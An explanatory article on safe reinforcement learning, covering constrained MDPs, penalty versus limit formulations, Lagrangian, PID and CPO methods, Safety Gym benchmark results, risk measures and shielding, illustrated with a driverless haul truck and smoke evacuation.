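# Safe reinforcement learning in autonomous mining and emergency evacuation

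## Trial-and-error learning and the kinds of safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and measuring the results. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as earning the highest cumulative reward while satisfying the safety constraints, both in training and in deployment.

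Those limits matter a great deal in mining and emergency evacuation. In an open-pit mine, the learning machine may be a loaded truck weighing several hundred tonnes. In a burning building, a bad decision can send people into smoke. Practice has lagged behind theory. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most applications of reinforcement learning up to that time were simulations that did not account for safety.

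### A haul truck as a learning problem

Suppose a learning program controls only the speed of a driverless truck that carries ore from a shovel to a crusher. The program is the agent, and everything it acts on, including the truck's engine and brakes, is the environment. Four times a second, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation that includes the truck's position, speed, load, gradient and distance to the next vehicle. It then picks an action, which is to accelerate, hold speed or brake. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that measures how well things are going. A designer might give +100 for each load delivered and −0.01 for each quarter of a second, so that quick trips score higher than slow ones.

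An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The policy can be a table if the problem is small, but for a problem as large as driving on a mine road it is usually a neural network. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

Mathematicians describe this set-up as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and may depend only on the present state and action, which limits what a designer can leave out of the state. If a long descent heats the brakes and hot brakes grip less, brake temperature belongs in the state. Without it, two situations that look identical to the agent would have different transition probabilities. The agent normally starts without knowing these probabilities and has to learn from experience.

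The agent's aim is the total reward over time, which researchers call the return. They usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and small changes in it can greatly change how much later rewards count. At four decisions a second, a reward one minute away is 240 steps away, and with γ = 0.99 it counts for only about 9 per cent of its full value. The reward for a load that reaches the crusher in ten minutes counts for almost nothing with γ = 0.99, but keeps nearly 80 per cent of its value with γ = 0.9999. Discounting shrinks future harm in the same way, so an agent with γ = 0.99 gives little weight to a collision that its present speed will cause a minute from now.

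### Why the agent must explore, and what that would do to a real truck

An agent that always repeated its best action so far would never find out whether another action was better, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results are uncertain. One common method is the ε-greedy strategy, which the teaching page *Interactive exploration of the k-armed bandit problem* describes as taking a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise.

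Trial-and-error learning of this kind is unacceptable on a real truck. An agent that decides four times a second for an eight-hour shift makes 115,200 decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of them are random and that 10 per cent of the random actions are unsafe. The truck then takes 1,152 unsafe actions per shift, or one every 25 seconds. Most would do no damage, since a quarter of a second of wrong acceleration is often recoverable. But cutting the random share to 1 per cent still leaves about 115 per shift, and early in training the non-random actions are hardly better informed. The agent also has to take a bad action to learn that it is bad, usually many times, because a single outcome in a noisy environment is weak evidence.

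### A penalty is a price

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the truck does something dangerous. This discourages unsafe behaviour without forbidding it. Bista's (2026) textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the designer scaled the penalty wrongly, or if its estimates are poor in unfamiliar states.

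This can easily happen with the truck. Suppose that taking a blind bend fast saves 12.5 seconds, worth 0.5 in reward, and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. A penalty of 100 reduces the expected reward by only 0.1 per pass, so a perfectly trained agent will speed. The penalty has to exceed 500 before slowing down becomes the better choice, or 5,000 if the true chance is one in ten thousand. Setting the penalty correctly therefore requires knowing the probability of a collision, which nobody knows before the truck has driven the bend.

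Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a more general case against fixed penalties in deep learning. In their small example, the task is to find the x between 0 and π/2 that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x within a limit. Here x can stand for the truck's speed, cos x for lost time and sin x for danger. With a danger limit of 0.5, the correct answer is x = π/6, a moderate speed. If the limit is replaced with a penalty, so that the task is to minimize cos x + c·sin x, no weight c gives that answer. For any weight below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which is full speed with twice the permitted danger. For any weight above 1, it is at zero, a standstill.

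This objection is somewhat weaker in reinforcement learning. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a finite problem with limits on expected cost becomes a linear program once policies may randomize, and that under suitable conditions a correct set of weights exists. However, the best policy may have to randomize. On the haul road, that could mean a truck takes the bend fast on some passes and slowly on others, and so respects the limit only on average.

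A penalty weight has no natural unit, so designers find it by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to lose half its parameters. Finding an acceptable penalty weight took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do the job in one. They also object that penalties weaken accountability, because raising a stated limit visibly relaxes the rule, while lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. A mine manager or fire authority can audit a stated limit but not a coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues do accept penalties for mere preferences, which for a truck would include fuel use and tyre wear.

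### Three strengths of limit

The alternative is to record harm separately from the reward, as a cost. A constrained MDP (CMDP), the standard framework for much of the field, is an MDP with a cost signal and a limit on its expected total. Let the truck's cost be 1 at any step where its stopping distance exceeds the clear road ahead, and 0 otherwise. A designer can limit this cost in three ways.

| Limit on | Condition | Meaning for the truck |
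|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average total cost per shift ≤ d | Over many shifts, the truck averages at most d unsafe steps per shift |
| Probability of harm | P(no unsafe step in the shift) ≥ 1 − δ | At most a fraction δ of shifts contain any unsafe step |
| Every step | cost = 0 at every step | The truck is never too fast to stop |

An expected-cost limit improves on a penalty because the designer sets the acceptable level of harm and the algorithm finds the penalty weight needed to meet it. However, the limit applies only to the average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses this kind of limit, states that it does not guarantee that every run stays under the threshold. Suppose two trucks are limited to an average of one unsafe step per shift. Truck A has exactly one in every shift. Truck B has none in 99 shifts out of 100 and a hundred in the remaining shift,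 which could mean driving too fast to stop for 25 seconds straight. Both trucks comply, and a penalty on each unsafe step would not distinguish them either, because their average penalty is the same.

A limit on the probability of harm, called a chance constraint, does separate the two trucks. If at most 5 per cent of shifts may contain an unsafe step, Truck B passes and Truck A fails. That ranking may be wrong for people near Truck B on one of its bad shifts, because the constraint counts only how many shifts are bad, not how severe they are. Some researchers therefore limit the average harm across the worst few per cent of runs, a measure called conditional value at risk.

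Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a suitably chosen expected-cost limit can imply a probability limit, but the two are not equivalent. In the truck's case, any shift with an unsafe step has a cost of at least 1, so an average cost of 0.01 means that at most 1 per cent of shifts contain one. Truck B shows that meeting the probability limit does not guarantee meeting the cost limit. Probability limits are also harder to work with. According to *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), small errors in the model can decide whether a policy complies, because they shift probability from one side of the threshold to the other.

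The meaning of a safety probability depends on the period it covers. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, define the probabilistic limit for each step, while Mestres and colleagues apply it to a whole run. A truck that is safe at each step with probability 99.999 per cent would have a 68 per cent chance of at least one unsafe step in a shift of 115,200 steps, if the steps were independent. Real violations tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but this level of per-step safety is still a weak guarantee for a whole shift.

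The strongest limit is a hard constraint, which must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a robot arm's maximum torque, where one excess can cause irreversible damage, and a car's minimum distance from other vehicles. A hard constraint rules out dangerous actions that a penalty would only discourage. For the truck, the constraint could be that its stopping distance, v²/2a at speed v and braking deceleration a, never exceeds the clear road ahead. At 40 km/h and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, that distance is about 41 metres, and it doubles to 82 metres if rain halves the deceleration. A controller that still uses the dry figure will report full compliance even when the truck cannot stop in time. This is an example of model mismatch, the difference between what a model predicts and what the real system does, which can undermine any hard guarantee.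 Bouvier (2024), in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that methods which correct unsafe actions need a precise model of the machine, and that developers of learned controllers typically lack one.

The weakest limit, on expected cost, in effect becomes the strongest when it is set to exactly zero, because costs are never negative and violations must then have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this to state a hard requirement inside a CMDP, and criticizes the usual practice of allowing some positive cost. But developers can only estimate expected cost from a finite number of runs. A thousand simulated shifts without a violation are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 shifts.

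Brunke and colleagues put expected-cost limits in the same bottom class as penalties and call both "soft". This is fair from the standpoint of a person beside the road, because neither guarantees that person's safety on any particular run, though the label seems harsh for a limit that anyone can state and check.

The strength of a limit is separate from the mechanism that enforces it. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares three mechanisms for the heating and cooling of buildings. The first is a fixed penalty. The second is a penalty whose weight rises while the average violation is above a threshold, which controls the average violation but not the violation at each step. The third, projection, leaves the reward unchanged and replaces the action with one that a model predicts will meet the requirement. Shields and predictive safety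 filters also intervene on actions, blocking or adjusting commands before a machine carries them out.

### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

A safety limit can apply to the finished policy, to the learning process, or to both, and published claims often cover only one. *SB-TRPO* addresses only the finished policy and assumes that training takes place in a simulator or a controlled environment where violations do no harm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* is stricter and requires every policy the agent executes during learning to meet the limit. Penalties and other soft methods offer little protection during learning because they let the agent explore all actions and states regardless of safety, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. However, they need no explicit model of the machine.

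Neither safety in training nor safety in operation guarantees the other. A truck may learn an excellent policy after crashing ten thousand times in a simulator. Another may have a spotless training record only because a filter corrected its commands, and Bista cautions that a policy trained this way may come to rely on the filter. If the filter is removed after training, the truck operates with a policy that has not been tested without it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining soft shaping of the reward in training with a hard filter in operation, which is sensible as long as failures in training cause no harm.

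Limits can also go out of date. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the common assumption that a constraint fixed at design time remains valid after deployment. Haul roads change with the weather and with every blast, so a speed limit set for a ramp last month may be wrong now.

### Where the exploration happens

Most exploration takes place in a simulator, where collisions do no damage and a computer can run many shifts at once. However, the agent learns to drive a simulated truck, which may behave differently from the real one, a problem called model mismatch. Some policies still work on real hardware. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and transferred them, without further training, to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. They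 also prove a bound on constraint violations during training, but acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet some of the proof's assumptions. The theorem therefore does not certify the robots' behaviour, which is experimental evidence only.

An agent can also learn from logs of human drivers without driving a truck itself, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. Training this way creates no new risk, but the logs cover only what the drivers did. Competent drivers do not descend a wet ramp at 60 km/h, so the logs don't show what happens when a truck does. Bista warns that the agent may overvalue actions that are absent from the logs, and that missing safety labels or a biased data set worsen the problem.

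The remaining place to train is on the real machine under supervision, typically at low speed in a closed area. This removes the mismatch but brings back the danger. If a supervisor needs a second and a half to react, the agent makes six decisions in that time, so human supervision cannot be the only protection. An automatic filter must also correct unsafe commands before they reach the brakes. As Bista stresses, the agent must then learn from the command the truck carried out rather than the one it proposed. Otherwise, it will attribute the filter's good result to its own dangerous proposal.

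### When stopping is safe

All of these protections are easier to build when the system has a safe fallback, an action that is always available and keeps the system safe. In one of Bista's examples, a drone that serves a communication network can fly to its charger. A mining vehicle can usually stop, which loses production but does not normally hurt anyone, so a filter that cannot confirm that a command is safe can brake. To stop safely, the truck needs working brakes and enough clear road, and it should not come to rest where the next truck cannot see it. The stopping-distance rule is useful because it keeps this fallback available at every step.

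A person in smoke can't stay safe by stopping, as a truck can. Harm accumulates, and fire engineers measure it as a fractional effective dose, which is the toxic gas inhaled so far as a share of the dose that incapacitates. Suppose, for illustration, that the smoke in a corridor adds 0.05 to the dose every minute, while the stairs take two minutes at 0.2 per minute. Leaving adds 0.4. Waiting adds less than that for the first eight minutes and more afterwards, and after twenty minutes the person collapses. If the smoke thickens, the dose from waiting rises faster. Some buildings have a protected stairwell or refuge where people can stop safely, but they have to reach it first.

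This difference changes which limits make sense. For the truck, "never too fast to stop" is a hard constraint that a controller can meet at every step. For the evacuee, "never in smoke" may already be impossible before the first decision, in which case a filter that rejects every harmful action would leave no action to choose. The designer has to limit the total dose instead, or the probability that it reaches the incapacitating level, and has to include the dose so far in the state. Exploration is also more restricted in evacuation, because an agent cannot practise on people in a real fire the way a truck can practise in an empty corner of the pit.

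## Learning within a limit on average harm in Safety Gym

A constrained MDP limits accumulated harm, such as an evacuee's total dose of smoke or a truck's unsafe steps per shift. Much of the research on such limits goes back to two projects by overlapping teams at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. The projects produced an algorithm called constrained policy optimization (2017) and a set of simulated robot tasks called Safety Gym (2019). In both, agents explored only in simulators. The limit affected only what the agent learned during training, and nothing checked the finished policy's commands before they reached the motors.

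### The price of a near-collision

Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost, usually discounted in the same way, and d the limit on that cost. The task in a CMDP is to

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A problem with several hazards can have a separate cost function and limit for each.

Suppose a haul truck has two routes to the crusher. The fast route gives a reward of 10 per trip and has a 0.08 chance of a near-collision. The slow route gives a reward of 7 and has a 0.01 chance. The mine allows an average of 0.03 near-collisions per trip. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, and always taking the slow one leaves two-thirds of the allowance unused. If the truck takes the fast route with probability p, its chance of a near-collision is 0.01 + 0.07p, which reaches 0.03 at p = 2/7. Its expected reward is then 7 + 3p, or about 7.86, the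 highest of any policy within the limit.

Over 1,000 trips, this truck takes the fast route about 286 times and has about 30 near-collisions, 23 of them on the fast route. It stays within the limit, but the risk on each fast-route trip is nearly three times the permitted average.

The Lagrangian method finds such a policy by turning the limit into a price. It charges a multiplier λ, which is never negative, for each unit of cost above the limit:

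L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the policy that maximizes L is also the best policy for an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc at each step, as Kushwaha and colleagues show. Any standard algorithm can search for it. To choose λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches for that λ. A policy within the limit has J_C(π) − d ≤ 0, so for any λ ≥ 0 its L is at least as large as its reward. Therefore, g(λ) is never below the best permitted reward. The λ that minimizes g gives the tightest upper bound on that reward, and under suitable conditions the two are equal.

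We can check this with the two routes. Always taking the fast route gives L = 10 − 0.05λ, and always taking the slow one gives L = 7 + 0.02λ. The larger of the two is smallest where the lines cross, at λ = 3/0.07, or about 43, where L is 7.86. This multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit is raised, so raising the limit from 0.03 to 0.04 would add about 0.43 to the truck's reward per trip.

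The mine does not know these probabilities in advance, so the algorithm has to find λ by trial and error. The slope of g at any λ is d − J_C for the policy that is best at that price. To reduce g, the algorithm moves λ against the slope:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty weight rises while the policy's average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. Bista notes that adding this to a standard algorithm requires only small code changes, which helps explain its popularity.

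### Why training overshoots the limit

If the truck starts with λ = 0 and η = 100, and its policy adapts at once to each new λ, the first nine policies all take the fast route. This is because the fast route is always better while λ is below about 43, and each round on it raises λ by 5. If a round lasts 1,000 trips, those nine rounds produce about 720 near-collisions, while the limit allows 270.

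After that, λ moves back and forth between 41 and 47, and the truck takes the fast route in two rounds out of seven. The average cost over these later rounds is exactly 0.03. But no round's policy is the right one, because each takes either the fast route every time or the slow route every time.

A neural network adapts much more slowly than this truck, which makes the swings larger. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the swings with control theory. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising for as long as average harm is above the limit. It peaks only when harm has come back down to the limit, and by then it is so high that harm drops well below the limit. The multiplier then slowly falls, and the cycle repeats. Proofs that the method converges have assumed that the multiplier changes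 more slowly than the policy, which implies many unsafe policies before the multiplier takes full effect.

A larger η shortens the swings, but Stooke and colleagues found that it eventually reduces reward, because the multiplier jumps between extremes. Their remedy is to calculate the multiplier from three quantities:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

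The first term responds to a violation immediately, and the last responds while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. Engineers call this arrangement a PID controller and use it widely in industry. In simulations of a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, the first term damped the oscillations at four different cost limits, and the last removed the overshoot. The method can react to costs only after observing them, so it reduces violations during training but can't rule them out.

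### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) set a more ambitious goal in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They wanted to keep every policy during training close to the limit, not only the last one. Each update of their algorithm, CPO, begins by running the current policy and recording what happens.

These records describe only the states that the current policy visits, so they are a poor guide to a very different policy. CPO therefore restricts the new policy to a trust region around the old one. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ, may not exceed a small number δ.

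Within the trust region, CPO treats expected reward and expected cost as straight-line functions of the network's weights. If Δθ is the change in the weights, the update is to

maximize g·Δθ subject to c + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c is the current excess J_C − d, and H describes how quickly the divergence grows. This small problem also has a multiplier, but CPO recomputes it at every update instead of accumulating past violations. Because the problem uses linear approximations of reward and cost, CPO then checks the proposed step against its estimates and shortens it until the constraint holds.

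In the two-route example, the only weight is p. Suppose the trust region allows p to change by at most 0.05 per update. A truck at p = 0.20 has an expected cost of 0.024, so p can rise by about 0.086 before reaching the cost limit. CPO raises p to 0.25, then to 2/7, and stops.

If the truck starts at p = 0.60, its cost is 0.052, and p would have to fall by 0.31 to meet the limit. No step inside the trust region can lower p that far, so CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as much as the trust region allows. Six recovery steps bring p to 0.30, and one ordinary step then brings it to 2/7. The truck breaks the limit throughout the recovery, so CPO's guarantee of near-compliance during training is most useful when the first policy is already safe.

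Achiam and colleagues also prove how far a single update can exceed the limit:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. The formula gives little practical assurance. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, for example, it allows the expected discounted cost to exceed the limit by about 1,400ε. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches about 0.07. The proof also assumes an exact solution of the update, which the practical algorithm only approximates. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to the cost, equal to a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

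The experiments with constrained policy optimization (CPO) used three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In the other, it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every experiment and kept it there. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of trust region usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. With the ant, it roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then the cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. A fixed penalty did worse. A weight of 1 let the ant incur very high costs, and a weight of 5 stopped it from learning to earn any reward.

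### The Safety Gym results of 2019

Two years later, a larger test reversed the ranking. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite with 18 constrained tasks that combine three robots, three jobs and two densities of hazards. The robots are a point, a car with two driven wheels and a four-legged machine called Doggo. The jobs are reaching a goal, pressing the correct button and pushing a box to a target. Depending on the task, the robot must avoid danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a path.

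Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and the experiments limit the average total cost of a 1,000-step episode to 25, without discounting. Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard algorithms that ignore costs, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and with Lagrangian versions of both. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, with three training runs per task, on a scale where PPO scores 100.

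| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (no limit) | 109.4 | 113.2 | 100.4 |
| PPO (no limit) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CPO | 78.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24 | 2.6 | 24.5 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97 to 98 per cent of the excess cost but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. CPO earned far more reward but left most of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that meets the limit above every policy that breaks it, so the Lagrangian methods ranked above CPO. They acknowledge that this contradicts the 2017 result and attribute the discrepancy to approximation errors in CPO that matter more in harder tasks.

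The finding carries extra weight because Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, also co-wrote this one. But Ray and colleagues tested CPO without the learned safety margin, which in 2017 had made up for nearly all of its approximation error. They also tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the results don't show any of them at its best.

The amount of reward lost to safety depended heavily on the robot. With the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57 per cent of PPO's reward with almost no excess cost. With Doggo, which has to coordinate four legs, TRPO-Lagrangian kept only 5 per cent and PPO-Lagrangian kept none. CPO's excess cost on Doggo was slightly higher than that of PPO, which has no cost limit. None of the constrained methods learned to make Doggo both useful and safe.

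The amount of harm during training would also be intolerable outside a simulator. Each point or car agent trained for 10 million steps. At the permitted rate of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, even a fully compliant training run would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), expressed hope for a self-driving car that could "learn to avoid accidents without actually having to experience them". Ray and colleagues concede that the standard algorithms they tested cannot do this, because these algorithms must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

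### Benchmarks and algorithms of 2025 and 2026

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison from robots to industrial planning. In its nine simulated environments, an agent schedules power plants, blends raw materials, manages stock or plans maintenance. These problems are closer to dispatching a fleet of trucks than to steering one. The study tested eight algorithms with a cost budget of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian again did best, meeting the budget in five environments, more than any other algorithm, and offering the best balance of reward and violations in three. CPO met the budget in four but never offered the best balance.

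Even the best methods did poorly in absolute terms. Ramanujam and colleagues counted a problem as reasonably solved if an algorithm came within 35 per cent of the best possible reward and kept its violation below 25. At least one algorithm managed this in five of the eight cases they discuss in detail. None did in the other three, which were a blending problem and two production schedules. A conventional optimization program solved the deterministic cases to the true optimum and met every constraint. Conventional optimization is therefore the better tool when a planner knows all the data in advance. Learning is more useful when breakdowns, weather or demand are uncertain, but the study had only one such case.

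Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that scheduling is so hard for these methods because a tiny change in an action can start a different sequence of jobs or exhaust a shared resource, so that a plan well inside its limits suddenly breaks them. Both CPO and the Lagrangian methods learn from gradients, which don't indicate that such a jump is near. Several algorithms also had very different constraint costs in evaluation than at the end of training, so a training curve that stays under the limit is weak evidence that the finished policy will.

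Oscillation is also a problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as a widely recognized difficulty, even for methods with a single multiplier. The paper uses a neural network to give each state its own multiplier, so that the penalty for danger can be higher at a blind bend than on an open road. This makes the instability worse, partly because the network can spread high multipliers from a hazard to safe states nearby. Much of the method is designed to counteract this instability.

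*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead refines the approach of Stooke and colleagues. Its controller estimates and compensates for disturbances that push the cost away from the limit, and it includes the PID method as a special case. The controller reduced oscillation in the experiments, but all of them were in simulation. Such controllers warrant some caution, because a PID-controlled method in SafeOR-Gym met the budget in just one environment, although it used a different underlying learner from the one Stooke and colleagues tested.

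### Rare disasters inside an acceptable average

A method can stay within its limit on average harm and still permit a disaster. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object that an expected cost averages the danger of one moment over a whole journey, although a collision can happen in a single step. Suppose a truck has a 1 in 100,000 chance per shift of a crash that the designer scores as a cost of 1,000. The crash adds only 0.01 to the average cost per shift. A limit of 25 gives the agent almost no incentive to avoid such a crash, and the agent may well finish training without ever experiencing one.

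A policy can also meet a limit on average harm and still be unsafe under particular conditions. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan air strikes in a wargame simulator. One agent met the limit on its average violation rate but broke the rules at almost four times the allowed rate in one of five scenarios.

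The simplest example from Bagci and colleagues carries over easily to a mine. Suppose the tolerable rate of violations is 5 per cent, and dry and wet days are equally common. A cautious plan that never fails on dry days and fails 10 per cent of the time on wet days meets the limit on average. If the limit applies to each kind of day separately, the truck has to do something safer on wet days, such as wait. In the original example, that change reduces the average reward from 0.80 to 0.55.

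An agent that always waits has a perfect safety record, but that record doesn't show whether a safe and useful plan exists. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a plan fails at most 5 per cent of the time takes at least 59 trials without a failure, and an agent that never tries the plan completes none of these trials.

Another reply is to limit the worst outcomes directly, through conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a total cost X and the worst 1 − α of runs, the definition is

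CVaR_α(X) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(0, X − ν)] / (1 − α)

The best ν is the value at which the worst runs begin, and the second term adds the average amount by which those runs exceed it. If Truck A takes one unsafe step in every shift, and Truck B takes 100 in one shift out of 100 and none in the others, both average one per shift. In the worst 5 per cent of shifts, Truck A still averages 1 but Truck B averages 20, so only Truck A meets a CVaR limit of 2.

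Both families of algorithm can use this measure. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) shows how it fits into the Lagrangian method, and *TRC* (2023) combines it with the trust region of CPO.

CVaR helps only if the cost reflects how bad an outcome is. On the two-route haul road, a trip either has a near-collision or does not. As long as the chance of one is below 5 per cent, the CVaR of the worst 5 per cent is 20 times that chance. A limit of 0.6 on it is therefore equivalent to the old limit of 0.03, and the truck still takes the fast route 2 times in 7. Estimating CVaR also takes many simulated shifts, since the worst 1 per cent of 1,000 shifts is only ten. And it can still miss very rare events. The 1-in-100,000 crash adds only about 1 to the CVaR of the worst 1 per cent, against a limit of 25.

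State augmentation approaches the problem differently, by telling the agent how much of its allowance is left. In the method of Sootla and colleagues, the remaining budget z starts at d and changes at every step:

z ← (z − cost) / γ

The division by γ accounts for the discounting of later costs. The state includes z, and once z falls below zero, every further step carries an infinite penalty. A truck with 20 unsafe steps left can then drive normally, while one with a single step left slows down. An ordinary CMDP policy can't make this distinction because its state doesn't record what has already happened on the shift. In theory, the budget now holds in every run, not only on average. The change is to the environment, so almost any learning algorithm can use it, and one trained policy can serve several budgets.

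In practice, the infinite penalty has to be replaced with a large finite one, which brings back some of the weaknesses of penalties. A limit that must hold in every run may also be impossible to meet. Both routes to the crusher carry some risk of a near-collision, so a truck with a budget of zero has to stay parked. With a budget of one near-collision per shift, the truck can set out, but if it has a near-collision it has to park until the shift ends. An evacuee's remaining tolerance for toxic gas is the same kind of budget.

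When no choice is perfectly safe, an agent can still try to stay out of danger for as long as possible. Lin and colleagues split the controller into two parts that learn at different speeds. The faster part chooses emergency actions that make the probability of remaining safe shrink as slowly as possible, even if the other part makes the worst possible choice. If that probability is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step, about 90 per cent of runs are still safe after 1,000 steps. The slower part then improves ordinary performance, using probabilities that assume the system has stayed safe. The designer has to specify every unsafe state in advance, and the theory covers only systems with a finite number of states. Lin and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and on one fixed-layout car task from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym.

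## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

Unlike CPO and the Lagrangian methods, a shield checks each action against a model of the hazards and blocks or replaces any that are too dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to reinforcement learning.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) tests a shield in two grids from MiniGridSafe, a collection of small simulated grid worlds. In one, the agent has to cross slippery tiles to a goal without touching lava. In the other, it has to reach the goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The agent explored only in the simulator, and the shield enforced the safety limit on every action during training.

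### The rule and the hazard model

The designer first writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its main operators are G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). "Never touch lava" becomes G ¬lava, where ¬ means "not".

A shield needs a rule whose violation always shows up within a finite time. "Never touch lava" qualifies because a run breaks it at the moment of contact, but "eventually reach the crusher" does not, because a truck that has not arrived may still get there later.

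Some rules depend on earlier events. Suppose a truck must stay out of a pit between a blast warning and the all-clear. A small automaton with the states "no warning", "warning active" and "rule broken" can track these events. The designer adds the automaton's state to the MDP's state, and the rule becomes an instruction never to reach "rule broken".

The hazard model needs only the features that affect safety. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) shielded a Pac-Man agent with a model that included the agent and the ghost but left out the coins. Each coin doubles the number of states because it can be present or absent, so leaving out twenty coins makes a model about a million times smaller. Even without the coins, the Pac-Man model had more than 100,000 states.

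A program called a probabilistic model checker then uses the model's transition probabilities to calculate how low a policy can keep the probability of breaking the rule, without any trial runs.

### A corridor worked by hand

A simple example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Cell 0 is lava, cell 4 is the exit, and a run ends when the agent reaches either one. In the three cells between them, the agent can move left or right, but the floor is slippery and one move in ten goes the opposite way.

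Let V(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ending in lava from cell s. It is 1 in the lava and 0 at the exit. For the other cells:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), summed over the possible next cells s′

V(s) = the smallest risk(s, a) of any action a

The risk of an action is therefore the chance of harm if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. Value iteration finds these numbers by starting with V = 0 in cells 1 to 3 and applying the two formulas repeatedly. In the first round, cell 1 gets a value of 0.1, because an agent moving right slips into the lava one time in ten. In the second round, cell 2 gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In the third, cell 3 gets 0.001 and cell 1 rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The values eventually settle, and give these risks:

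| Cell | Risk of moving right | Risk of moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.901 |
| 2 | 0.0122 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0110 |

A shield with a threshold of 0.02 permits both moves in cell 3 but only the move right in cell 2. In cell 1, neither move meets the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer call such a state dangerous, and their shield then permits only the least risky action, which here is moving right.

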